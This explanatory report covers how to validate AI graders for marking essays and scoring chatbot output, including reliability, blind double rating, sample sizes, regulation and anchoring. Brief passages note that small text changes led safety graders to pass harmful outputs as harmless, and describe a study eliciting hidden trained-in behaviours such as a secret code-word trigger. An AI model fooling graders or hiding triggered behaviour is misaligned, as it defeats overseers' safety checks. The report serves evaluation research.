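# Validating AI graders before use: several independent evaluators, reliability reports and pilot tests

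## What AI graders do and what a validation protocol checks

An AI grader is an automated system that assigns a score or a verdict to a piece of work. Most current graders use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The grader also includes the instructions given to the model (the prompt), the written criteria and scale (the rubric), the model's settings and any rule that combines several outputs into one result. Changing any of these can change the scores. Validating an AI grader means collecting evidence, before anyone relies on it, that its scores are stable and accurate enough for a particular job. A validation protocol is the planned series of checks that produces this evidence.

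### The two main uses

One use is marking student work. Singapore's education ministry has a tool, Markly, that helps teachers mark geography essays, and Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, reported that English, history and social studies were next. Universities are also looking for ways to reduce their markers' workload, though Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes research in which language models marked more generously than people. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the only marker of a regulated qualification. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson sees more promise in supporting roles, such as checking the marks people give.

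The other use is scoring the output of AI models. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot may have many thousands of answers to assess, more than people can read in the time available. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three jobs language models do in this role: measuring how well a model performs, improving a model during training, and creating or labelling data.

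In safety testing, a grader's errors can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Testers send the model requests for harmful content, and an AI grader counts how often it complies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A grader that misses 40 of them and makes no other mistakes reports a rate of 6% instead of 10%. A grader that catches all 100 but also flags 5% of the 900 harmless answers reports 14.5%.

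Automated safety graders can overcount or undercount harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and found that the graders overstated how often models gave harmful answers. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to the text led safety graders to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless.

### How a language model returns a score

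A single language model used as a grader is called a judge. The simpler of the two ways it can work is direct scoring, in which the judge sees one piece of work and gives it a mark. Suppose a geography question worth two marks is "Why are cities warmer at night than the countryside around them?" The rubric gives one mark for naming a cause and another for explaining how it works. The prompt contains the question, the rubric and a pupil's answer ("Cities have lots of concrete and tarmac"), and asks for a short reason followed by a whole number from 0 to 2. The judge might reply that the answer names a cause but does not explain that these surfaces store heat by day and release it after dark, and end with "Score: 1". Ordinary software then extracts the number.

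In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, endorsed a wrong answer. The question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 chose $295 and called it correct, writing 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same problem without the two answers, it got $280.

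A model that can solve a problem may still grade answers to it badly. In a small test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 in 20 when they had it solve each problem first and then put its solution into the prompt as a reference. Models have become far better at arithmetic since 2023, but their ability to grade a task still needs to be checked separately from their ability to do it.

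In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of things to compare, so six chatbots make 15 pairs and 20 make 190. Direct scoring avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and its scores may drift if someone replaces the underlying model.

### From essay engines to general-purpose judges

Automated marking is much older than chatbots. The simplest engines apply a fixed rule, such as one mark for any answer containing the word "oxygen", with a list of misspellings to accept. To build essay-scoring systems, developers took essays that people had already marked, measured features such as length or vocabulary complexity, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the human mark from those features. Such systems are well established in the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign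 language. The essays were mostly short, about 300 words, and the engines scored the quality of the writing more than its content. Later developers trained neural networks on marked answers, or further trained an existing language model, such as Google's BERT, on them. Williamson explains that human judgement entered all these trained systems through the marks they learned to predict.

General-purpose language models made that training optional, since a user could put a mark scheme in the prompt. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and studied it systematically. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and gathered about 3,000 votes comparing them from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two humans agreed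 with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and comparisons in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When both were included and counted as ties, GPT-4 still agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but the rates fell to 66% and 63%.

Researchers adopted AI judges quickly, and in 2025 Chehbouni and colleagues argued that they had done so before the evidence supported it. Researchers usually justified a judge by showing that its scores correlated with human ratings, but the human raters often had vague instructions, and the judge did not always get the same ones. Their example is SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Later papers asked judges to rate fluency from 1 to 3, from 1 to 10 or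 from 1 to 100, some with a new definition of fluency and one with none. A correlation between such scores is hard to interpret. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that their review was selective, so it shows that these mismatches happen but not how common they are.

They doubted that language models were capable enough to evaluate some kinds of work, but this part of their case is dated because newer models are much more capable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, released in 2024, picked the correct answer 66.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, picked it 95.6% of the time. Their complaint about evidence has held up better. About half of the 21 judges moved at least four places in the ranking from one test set to another, and Llama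 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to near the bottom on JudgeBench, so a judge's good result on one kind of work is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the repeatability of scores. Test-retest reliability is whether a judge gives the same essay the same mark when it sees it again later. Inter-rater reliability is how closely two raters agree when they mark the same essay. (A rater, here, is always a person.) Validity is how far the scores measure what they are supposed to measure and support the use that someone makes of them. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Markers would all agree on a pupil's score, but the score would be a poor guide to how well the pupil writes.

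Random error scatters scores and lowers reliability, while systematic error shifts them in a consistent direction and lowers validity. Averaging many scores from the same judge reduces only random error. If a judge marks every essay one grade too high, the average of a hundred repeats will still be one grade too high.

Norman and colleagues describe the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first of two answers. If it grades the same 100 pairs three times, it gives the same verdicts each time, so its test-retest reliability is perfect. But its accuracy depends entirely on the order of the answers. If the better answer comes first in 50 of the pairs, the judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance. It would score 100% on RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs that always lists the better answer first, so Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the order before using the set.

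Checking only repeatability can lead to choosing a judge that is biased and often wrong. Of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Its bias score was 0.192, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 0.5 (the maximum). On JudgeBench, it found the correct answer only 64.5% of the time.

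Agreement with human marks can also mislead. Williamson points out that using answer length as a factor may bring an engine's marks closer to human marks, even when length is irrelevant to what the exam is meant to assess. Such an engine could agree well with examiners until pupils found out and began to pad their answers. Agreement is therefore only one piece of evidence for validity, and its value is limited by the quality of the human marks.

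### Why several evaluators, and what "independent" means

Exam boards had to deal with inconsistent markers long before AI. Their standard remedy is double marking, in which two people mark the same script and the board compares the results. England's boards cannot afford to do this for every script, so they do it selectively. The same reasoning applies to AI graders. A single mark reflects both the quality of the essay and the tendencies of the marker, and the two can't be separated without a second mark for comparison.

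The level of agreement between two human raters provides a baseline for judging an AI grader. Suppose two raters give the same grade to 70 essays out of 100. An AI grader that matches one of them on 68 is doing about as well as a second person would. If the two raters had agreed on 95, matching on 68 would be a poor result.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators usually validate an AI grader. Several people rate each item, the evaluators combine those ratings into one reference rating, and they compare the grader's rating with it. The paper also notes that some items have no single right rating, which makes this procedure difficult to apply. Whether a remark is toxic, for instance, can depend on the cultural context, so two careful raters may disagree without either being wrong.

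These checks work only if the evaluators are independent, which partly means that nobody sees another's score before giving their own. In the MT-Bench study, when a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better, and perhaps it could, but a rater who has seen the AI's verdict is no longer an independent check on it. Examiners call this anchoring, and Williamson notes that having the person and the AI mark in parallel avoids it.

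The other requirement, that evaluators share no source of error, is harder to meet. Two raters who never confer will still make the same mistake if a bad training example taught both to misread the rubric. An AI grader trained on one examiner's marks can pick up that examiner's biases, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the marks are right. AI judges built on similar models also tend to make mistakes on the same items. Independent evaluators should still use the same rubric, since otherwise they would be measuring different things.

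### The steps of a protocol

A protocol that draws on both exam marking and AI evaluation runs roughly in this order:

1. Decide what the grader is for and how much evidence that use needs.
2. Collect reference ratings on a sample of real work from several independent people.
3. Set a pass mark, then measure how well the grader agrees with the raters and the raters with one another.
4. Test the grader for inconsistency and bias.
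5. Find out whether a panel of several judges does better than one.
6. Correct the results for the errors that the checks have exposed.
7. Publish a report of the evidence, including the failures.
8. Run a pilot under realistic conditions, then decide whether to deploy.

No validation protocol is universally accepted. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) still found no standard practice for evaluating with language models, and proposed 45 questions for users to answer, including whether something should be evaluated at all. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides validation into four questions: whether the verdicts are right, whether they resist bias, whether judges used together make independent errors, and whether an outsider can audit the process. Norman and colleagues propose a shorter list of minimum checks. They would correct agreement for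 chance, swap the order of answers, repeat each run at least three times and use at least two contrasting test sets. They would also require any judge with a test-retest score above 0.95 to show low position bias before they called it reliable.

These proposals differ in substance as well as length. A user could complete every step of the Norman protocol on public test sets without anyone rating the kind of work the grader will be used on. That seems too little for most uses, because the rankings in the Norman results changed so much between test sets, which is why step 2 is included above.

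The order of the steps is also debatable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether a judge's scores stay stable when the prompt is changed by a typing error, a line break or a synonym. Only judges that pass are then compared with people. The first check needs no human ratings, so a team can drop an erratic judge before paying anyone to rate a validation set, and may want to run a quick version of step 4 before step 2.

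## Deciding what the grader is for and how much evidence it needs

### The intended-use statement

Before collecting any ratings, the people who plan to use an AI grader should write down what they will use it for. Half a page is often enough. This statement should cover the decision the scores will inform, the work the grader will score, what happens when a score is wrong, and who is responsible for the final score.

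A school might write: "The grader will propose marks out of 20 for Year 10 history essays, which pupils type in class in 45 minutes. These marks make up 15% of the year's grade, and the grade affects which set a pupil joins. The class teacher reads every essay, decides the mark and deals with appeals." A company testing a chatbot might write: "The grader will decide whether each of 2,000 answers to dangerous requests, all in English, gives real help. We will use the total to decide whether to release the model. Missing a harmful answer is worse than flagging a harmless one. The head of safety testing signs off the result."

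How the scores will be used determines which errors matter. If a grader gives every essay two marks too many, the order of the essays stays the same, so a teacher could still use the scores to pick a prizewinner. But if the teacher used them to decide who passes, some pupils who should fail would pass.

The description of the work should match what the grader will receive. Pupils in England write most exam answers by hand, as Joanna Williamson points out in the Ofqual working paper, so software has to turn the scans into text before a language model can mark them. Transcription tools that use language models sometimes replace an unusual word with a common one or correct an apparent mistake. Even a grader that did well on typed essays could then credit pupils for words they misspelled.

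An AI grader needs more evidence behind it when the stakes are higher or when it has a larger role in the scoring. Suppose it marks a 20-mark essay two marks too low. The pupil loses 1.5 percentage points of the final grade if the essay counts for 15% of it, but 10 if the essay is the whole grade. Bennett and Zhang, measurement researchers quoted by Joanna Williamson, also want more evidence for a score that is used alone than for one that only checks a person's score. In *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a guide from the US testing organisation ETS, McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) decline to set one pass mark for all graders and expect each testing programme to justify its own, based on how it will use the scores and what harm could follow.

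The last item, who answers for the score, is easy to leave vague. Joanna Williamson thinks it essential to specify who is accountable for the final mark, whether the person or the AI system makes the decision, and what any "human in the loop" does. Even then, some cases are unsettled, such as whether it counts as human review if statisticians watch the overall pattern of AI marks but never read a script.

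### Ways of combining human and AI scoring

The International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers list five arrangements in their 2025 guidelines, which Joanna Williamson summarises:

1. The AI grader scores everything, and nobody reviews the scores.
2. The AI grader scores everything, and people review some of the scores.
3. The AI grader scores some responses and people score the rest.
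4. A person and the AI grader both score every response.
5. People score everything.

If a person and the AI grader both score every response, someone has to decide how to use the two marks. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (David Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) describes three options. Suppose a person gives an essay 14 out of 20 and the AI grader gives it 10. Under automated quality control, the essay goes to a second person if the gap between the marks exceeds a set limit. Under equal weighting, the essay gets the average, 12, though a large gap may still lead to a second human reading. In a composite score, the two marks carry different weights. With weights of 0.7 for the person and 0.3 for the grader, the essay gets 12.8.

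The grader's role affects how much its bias can distort final marks. If it scores every essay two marks too low, equal weighting lowers every final mark by one, and the 0.7/0.3 composite lowers it by 0.6. Under quality control, the bias changes which essays get a second reading, but the AI's marks don't count toward the result.

The arrangements also differ in how much human work they save. Suppose an exam board has 10,000 essays. If people review every AI mark, they still have to read all 10,000. Joanna Williamson sees no efficiency gain in this, and adds that reviewers may anchor on the AI's mark or approve it uncritically, though developers could learn a great deal from the resulting data. If a person and the AI grader mark in parallel, and 8% of essays need a second human reading, people do 10,800 readings. That is more work than ordinary single marking but far less than the 20,000 readings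 of full double marking. Parallel marking also avoids anchoring. The board still has to check whether disagreements are more common for some groups of pupils, for instance because of their language patterns.

Checking a 5% sample of AI marks would take only 500 readings, but Joanna Williamson notes that this approach puts a large burden of proof on the exam board, and that experts have not agreed how much evidence would be enough. The board would also have to decide what to do when a checker finds a bad mark. If nobody can explain the mark, the board may have to re-mark every script. With an explanation, it could re-mark only the affected scripts, but people and the AI grader would then have marked different pupils' work, in practice by slightly different criteria.

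The same unfairness arises if the AI grader marks most essays and people mark the ones it is likely to get wrong. Two pupils who write equally good essays could get different marks because one essay was unusual enough to go to a person. This arrangement may use people's time efficiently, but the board would have to test the rule that routes the essays as well as the grader.

Another option is to split the criteria, for example by having the AI grader mark spelling and grammar while a person marks the argument. This risks counting the same quality twice. If the person also gives credit for clear sentences, a fluent writer gains marks under both headings.

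### What regulators allow

Ofqual prohibits using AI as the only marker, which rules out scoring with no human review. The rule dates from a 2024 policy statement, and Joanna Williamson's working paper, which Ofqual published on 14 January 2026, restates it. Ofqual argues that marking decisions require human judgement and that AI brings risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency. A more accurate model would reduce some of these risks, but using it as the only marker would still break the rule because the mark would not rest on a person's judgement.

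Transparency matters partly because Ofqual's conditions require exam boards to take account of all the admissible evidence in a pupil's answer. A board can give a language model the whole answer, but Joanna Williamson notes that the board could not tell without further investigation whether the model had based its mark on only the first half.

Some philosophers object that this holds AI to a higher standard than people. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that neural networks are not substantially more opaque than human decision-makers. Maclure replied in 2021 that important human decisions don't depend on one person's reasoning, because institutions have procedures to catch individual errors. Exam marking has such procedures, since examiners train on common scripts and exam boards monitor their marks. Maclure's reply is a good reason to require similar checks on an AI grader, but a weaker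 reason for a permanent ban, because an exam board might be able to build those checks.

Ofqual is keener on AI in quality assurance, where people remain the main markers. An AI grader could flag marks that look wrong, identify examiners who need more training or pick out unusual scripts. If it misses an error, the pupil is no worse off than under human marking alone, but false alarms would waste examiners' time.

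The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, allows AI grading but classes some of it as "high-risk". Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk management, data governance, human oversight and registration in an EU database. The category covers systems that educational institutions use to evaluate learning outcomes, but not a grader that scores chatbot answers for a developer, because no learner is involved.

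The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) separate summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps someone learn. A system is high-risk if its marks count towards a final grade, even if it only proposes them. A pronunciation tool that gives feedback to learners is not high-risk, provided teachers don't use its output for grades. The school in the earlier example would therefore have a high-risk system, even though the teacher reads every essay. The law firm Freshfields says that one of the most significant clarifications in the draft is that human involvement does not exempt a system.

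There are narrow exemptions from the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives the example of a tool that studies a teacher's past grading and flags sudden departures from it for a person to investigate. A tool that checks the teacher by marking each essay itself may not qualify. Under the draft guidelines, any system that profiles people remains high-risk, and profiling includes automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their academic path. So a quality-assurance grader of the kind Ofqual encourages could still be high-risk in the EU.

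These duties do not yet apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the EU has moved the start date for education systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use them as a benchmark.

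### Four claims about AI and human scores

The intended-use statement should also specify how the AI grader's scores are supposed to relate to human ones. In 2013 David Williamson set out four possible claims for essay-scoring systems, which Joanna Williamson recommends settling at the outset. Each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The score forecasts the mark a person would have given. | Close agreement with people on the same kind of work |
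| Complement | The grader measures some qualities better than people do, and others worse. | Tests of which qualities each measures well, and of whether the two together cover everything that matters |
| Replication | The grader does exactly what people do, including their mistakes. | Agreement, plus evidence that the grader responds to the same features of the work |
| Improvement | The grader keeps the strengths of human marking and removes its faults. | Evidence from outside the human marks that the grader's scores are better |

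Developers usually make the complement claim when they combine human and automated marks in an important exam. They argue that people can judge the whole essay, while the machine is more consistent. Few aim for replication, since it would preserve the inconsistency that automation could reduce. Improvement is the long-term goal.

David Williamson argued that if agreement with people is the only evidence for a grader, it can only support the claim that the grader predicts people's marks. A grader can give the same marks as people for different reasons, as the engine that rewarded long answers did. If the pupils who argue well usually also spell well, a grader that rewards only spelling will agree closely with the teachers. It will give a poor mark to a dyslexic pupil with an excellent argument, but there are few such pupils, so the agreement figure will barely change.

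Joanna Williamson draws a related point from the ETS guide. Two people usually disagree about an essay because of a quirk of one or the other, whereas a person and an AI grader may disagree because human and automated marking differ systematically. Two human raters might disagree on 30 essays out of 100, spread across the class. An AI grader might disagree with one of them on only 28 and still be the less fair marker, if most of those essays came from pupils writing in a second language.

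Agreement with human raters is an even worse guide to whether a grader is better than they are. A more accurate grader will disagree with the raters where they are wrong, but a bad grader will disagree with them too. Evaluators need another measure to tell the two apart, such as the pupils' results on related tests or the judgment of senior examiners who have studied the disputed essays closely.

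For some jobs, a grader only needs to predict human scores. If a developer wants to estimate how human raters would score 50,000 chatbot answers, the grader's method may not matter, as long as the answers resemble those in the validation set. But a prediction can't be more valid than the scores it predicts. Bennett and Zhang accepted that automated scores could stand in for human ones if the human scores were fully valid and the agreement was close to perfect, but they thought it unlikely that any real exam would meet the first condition.

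### What the main frameworks ask for

All the main frameworks from educational testing require more than agreement with human scores. Williamson and colleagues wrote theirs with an automated second marker in mind. It covers, in order, whether the grader's capabilities suit the task and rubric, agreement with human scores, comparisons with independent measures, the stability of scores across tasks and test versions, and the effect on decisions about the people tested. Evaluators then repeat many of the statistical checks for separate groups of test-takers, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

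The ETS guide by McCaffrey and colleagues covers human as well as automated scoring, from question design to rater monitoring and score reporting. Under the guide, evaluators should judge any change to the scoring by its effect on the whole testing process. For example, a cheaper grader might add so much work in appeals that it saves no money.

Casabianca and colleagues, in a 2024 framework that Joanna Williamson reproduces in part, added evidence that is specific to generative AI. Unlike many older engines, a general-purpose language model that works from a prompt has neither training on human marks nor features that an expert can inspect. Casabianca and colleagues would have its users:

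- record why they chose the model, and how they wrote the prompt and selected any examples in it
- test whether scores repeat over time, and how any variation affects the reliability of reported scores
- ask experts to compare the model's written reasoning with what the test is meant to measure
- use saliency methods, which estimate which words most influenced a score, to look for differences between groups
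- report the data used to train the underlying model, and its results on established fairness measures.

A careful team can do the first two, but the others are harder. A language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the score, and Naismith and colleagues warned in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations of its ratings could be rationalisations. Lottridge and colleagues found in 2024 that saliency values could not yet explain AI marks satisfactorily. Users of a commercial model generally can't report details of its training data that the developer hasn't disclosed. Teams are likely to learn more by testing directly how scores change as the work changes and how well they match human marks for each group.

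Casabianca and colleagues also applied their framework to GPT-4's scores on a high-stakes writing test. They judged the evidence too weak to justify using the scores without human ratings or scores from ETS's older engine, e-rater. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how accurately current models mark. But a study of a new model would also have to fill the gaps they named, in repeatability and in the size of the sample with human marks.

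A 2024 roadmap by Dorsey, Michaels and Ferrara guides teams through building a case for automated marking of essays and short answers. Dorsey and colleagues believe that scoring engines typically assess only a small fraction of what a full definition of good writing includes. A team that accepts this would list the parts of the rubric its grader can assess and leave the rest to people.

### Evidence for each new use

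Evidence that an AI grader marks history essays well does not readily carry over to chemistry answers, even though a general-purpose language model can mark both with only a change of prompt. Bennett and Zhang argued in 2015 that a scoring engine can be validated only for a particular purpose, type of task and group of people, not in general. They were writing about older systems, but Joanna Williamson thinks that much of their argument applies to current AI, whose behaviour on a new task is hard to predict. Norman and colleagues' finding that judges' rankings changed greatly from one test set to another is consistent with this.

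Researchers disagree about how finely to divide a grader's uses. Schneider and colleagues recommended in 2023 that examiners check an automated grader on the actual questions in each exam, because accuracy can vary considerably from one question to the next. That means paying people to mark some of the answers first, which Schneider's team called a "major hurdle". Joanna Williamson allows a less demanding approach. If a grader has performed very steadily on many questions of one type in one subject, that record can support its use on similar new questions, as long as experts can also explain why it should work on them.

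The more pupils answer a question, the smaller the share of the marking work that validation takes up. Suppose two people each mark a validation set of 300 answers to one question, making 600 markings. If 200,000 pupils answer the question, that is 0.3% of the work of marking every answer once. If 2,000 pupils answer it, that is 30%, and automation saves much less work. England's exam boards have plenty of pupils in popular subjects, but they rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand, so they would have to collect the human marks in the few weeks available for marking. Validation is easier for tests that repeat similar tasks with similar candidates, because each round adds to the evidence for the next.

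Tate and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies may change their models without notice, so the evidence a school collected in the autumn might come from a different grader than the one it uses in the spring. The intended-use statement should therefore name the exact model version if the supplier lets users stay on one. It should also list the changes that would require a new check, such as a different prompt, a new type of question or a new group of pupils.

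## Collecting reference ratings from several people

A team checks its AI grader against reference ratings, the human scores for a sample of real work called the validation set. A sound procedure for collecting them has six steps:

1. Draw a sample that represents the work the grader will score.
2. Keep it apart from any work used to write or adjust the prompt.
3. Train the raters and check that they can apply the rubric.
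4. Have at least two people, and preferably three, score each item without seeing anyone else's score or the AI's.
5. Measure how well the raters agree before anyone settles their disagreements.
6. Keep every individual rating, as well as the final one.

### Drawing the sample

The intended-use statement defines the work to sample from. A school that wants help with Year 10 history essays could list all of last year's essays and pick some at random. Teachers who choose by hand will tend to pick complete, legible and typical essays. The sample should also include half-finished and off-topic ones, because the grader will have to score those too.

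A team should use separate essays for adjusting the prompt and for validating it, because people adjust a prompt until it does well on the essays they are using. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 essays, and each prompt would agree with the raters 80% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 87% through luck alone. In practice the errors would overlap and the inflation would be smaller, but the best score would still be too high. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the validation results, it needs fresh essays for the next check.

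### How many items to rate

The more items people rate, the more precisely the team can estimate how often the grader agrees with the human raters. For a measured agreement rate p on n items, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 85% agreement, 100 items give a margin of 7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 92%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so a margin of 3.5 points takes 400 items. A margin of 2 points takes about 1,225.

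Checks on particular groups need enough items from each group. If 10% of the 400 essays come from pupils writing in a second language, the agreement rate for those pupils is based on 40 essays and has a margin of error of 11 points.

The formula also assumes that the items are unrelated, which is often untrue. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked an AI judge that scored long research reports against detailed criteria. Their sample had 254 criteria from only ten reports, and a judge that misreads a report may get several of its criteria wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items in each cluster and r is the correlation between items within a cluster. With about 25 criteria per report and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 254 criteria would carry about as much information as 74 unrelated ones.

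A pilot can help set the sample size. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people's opinions of a chatbot depend on what they have been told about it. Participants used a chatbot to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and make up funny acronyms, and OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the results. To validate GPT-5, the researchers first had people score 18 submissions, one from each combination of chatbot and description in the study. They measured how consistent these scores were and used the result in a power analysis, which estimates how many items a study needs for a given chance of detecting an effect. For an 80% chance, they needed 54 submissions per task.

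Detecting some agreement takes fewer items than measuring it precisely. A correlation of 0.30 measured on 54 items has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.53, which ranges from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one. A team that wants to know how good its grader is should choose an acceptable margin of error and calculate how many items that requires. It should also treat the pilot's estimate of consistency as rough, because it comes from only 18 items.

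### Oversampling rare scores

A random sample may contain very few of the cases that matter most. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, a random sample of 400 answers will include about 20 harmful ones. If the grader catches 16 of those 20, its estimated catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

The remedy is to oversample, which means taking more of the rare cases than a random draw would. Nobody knows in advance which answers are harmful, but the team can sort them by the grader's verdict and draw a set number from each group. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) used this approach in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, which compares two methods for getting an AI model to describe hidden behaviour it learned in training, such as switching to French after a secret code word. An AI judge decided whether each description was right.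 Eight test models, two methods and two possible verdicts made 32 groups. The researchers drew seven descriptions from each group, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 173.

Results from such a sample need reweighting, because the sample no longer has the same mix as the real work. Suppose a grader flags 500 of 10,000 chatbot answers as harmful, and raters check 100 answers from each group:

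| Grader's verdict | All answers | Answers checked | Harmful, according to raters | Estimated harmful in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 80 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 100 | 2 | 190 |

In the sample, the grader caught 80 of the 82 harmful answers, or 98%. But each unflagged answer in the sample stands for 95 real ones, while each flagged answer stands for only 5. After reweighting, the grader caught about 400 of 590 harmful answers, or 68%. (The same weights can also correct the reported total of harmful answers.)

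This estimate depends heavily on the two harmful answers that raters found among the unflagged ones. If they had found one, the catch rate would be 81%, and if they had found four, it would be 51%. A team that cares most about missed harm should check many more unflagged answers, even though most will be harmless. Kutsyk and Zieliński's weighted results for each model and method have the same weakness because they rest on about seven descriptions per verdict.

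### Training and qualifying raters

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) list three things that help a new rater with a subjective task: written instructions with a rubric, scored examples, and an expert's explanation of each score. They consider the explanations particularly important, but few collections of ratings include them, because writing reasons takes much longer than giving a number.

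One example of a vague rubric asks people to rate the complexity of short stories from 1 to 5. A story gets 3 if it has some complexity "but lacks depth in certain areas", and 4 if it is mostly complex "with minor areas lacking depth". Two careful raters could easily disagree about which description fits. A rewritten version gives 3 to a story that introduces several elements without developing or connecting them well, and 4 to one that weaves several developed elements together.

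Zhang and colleagues produced the new wording with a language model. The model reasoned its way to a score for stories that people had already rated, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that ended in the human score. They then had a model turn the common patterns in that reasoning into clearer instructions. AI judges using the new rubrics agreed more with people and with one another on stories held back for testing. The researchers did not test whether the new wording helps human raters. A team could draft a rubric this way, but should have people try it on a few items before giving the final version to both the raters and the grader.

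In a typical training session, raters might score ten practice essays alone, compare their scores and discuss the differences. They could then take a qualifying test of 20 essays that senior examiners have already marked. The team might accept raters who match the examiners' marks on at least 16. The test needs some borderline essays, since almost anyone can recognise a very good or very bad one. None of the practice or test essays should appear in the validation set.

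A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend heavily on the raters' backgrounds. Kutsyk and Zieliński used the first author and three unpaid volunteers as raters. They measured agreement on whether a description matched the hidden behaviour using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. The judge's kappa was 0.61 with the author but only 0.31 with the volunteers' majority. The author may have understood the material better, but may also have shared the assumptions built into the judge, so the higher figure is not necessarily more trustworthy.

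### Blind scoring and asking whether a score is reasonable

In blind scoring, raters see the work, the rubric and any reference material the rubric calls for, but not anyone else's score. Morabito and colleagues hid GPT-5's scores from their raters, along with which chatbot had helped with each submission and what the user had been told about that chatbot. Kutsyk and Zieliński hid the judge's verdict and the method used to produce each description.

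Some researchers instead show people the AI's score and ask whether they accept it. This is quicker, and the agreement figures tend to look impressive. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small AI models that inspect photographs of factory products for defects. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance and style, and also gave an overall score from 1 to 5. Five experts then checked a random sample of 370 questions. They saw the reference answer, the model's answer, GPT-5's score and its explanation, and marked whether they agreed. They agreed 93.8% of the time.

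Shi and colleagues used a similar design. Five people read the reports and marked the judge's score and reasoning on each of the 254 criteria as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" in 97.5% of the 1,270 judgments, and all five chose it for 88.6% of the criteria.

Anchoring makes these figures hard to interpret. A rater who would have given a 3 when scoring blind may accept a 4 with a plausible explanation. Since "reasonable" covers a range of scores, the same person might accept anything from 2 to 4. Raters could therefore approve almost all the scores from a judge that was one point too generous on every item, even if it passed many answers that should fail.

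This could easily happen with some of the *RobustMAD* results. Arunan and colleagues had a second judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, score one model's answers. It gave almost every answer a 5 for style and clarity, while GPT-5 gave some of them a 4. An expert who saw either score would probably have accepted it, so we couldn't tell from the approval which judge was closer to the expert's own view.

Arunan and colleagues knew that blind scoring was the best protection against anchoring. They rejected it because giving five linked scores to hundreds of answers would tire the experts, and a smaller sample might not have been useful. To reduce anchoring, they instead chose experts who had not helped to write or check the questions. These experts had no reference answers of their own to defend, but they could still anchor on GPT-5's score.

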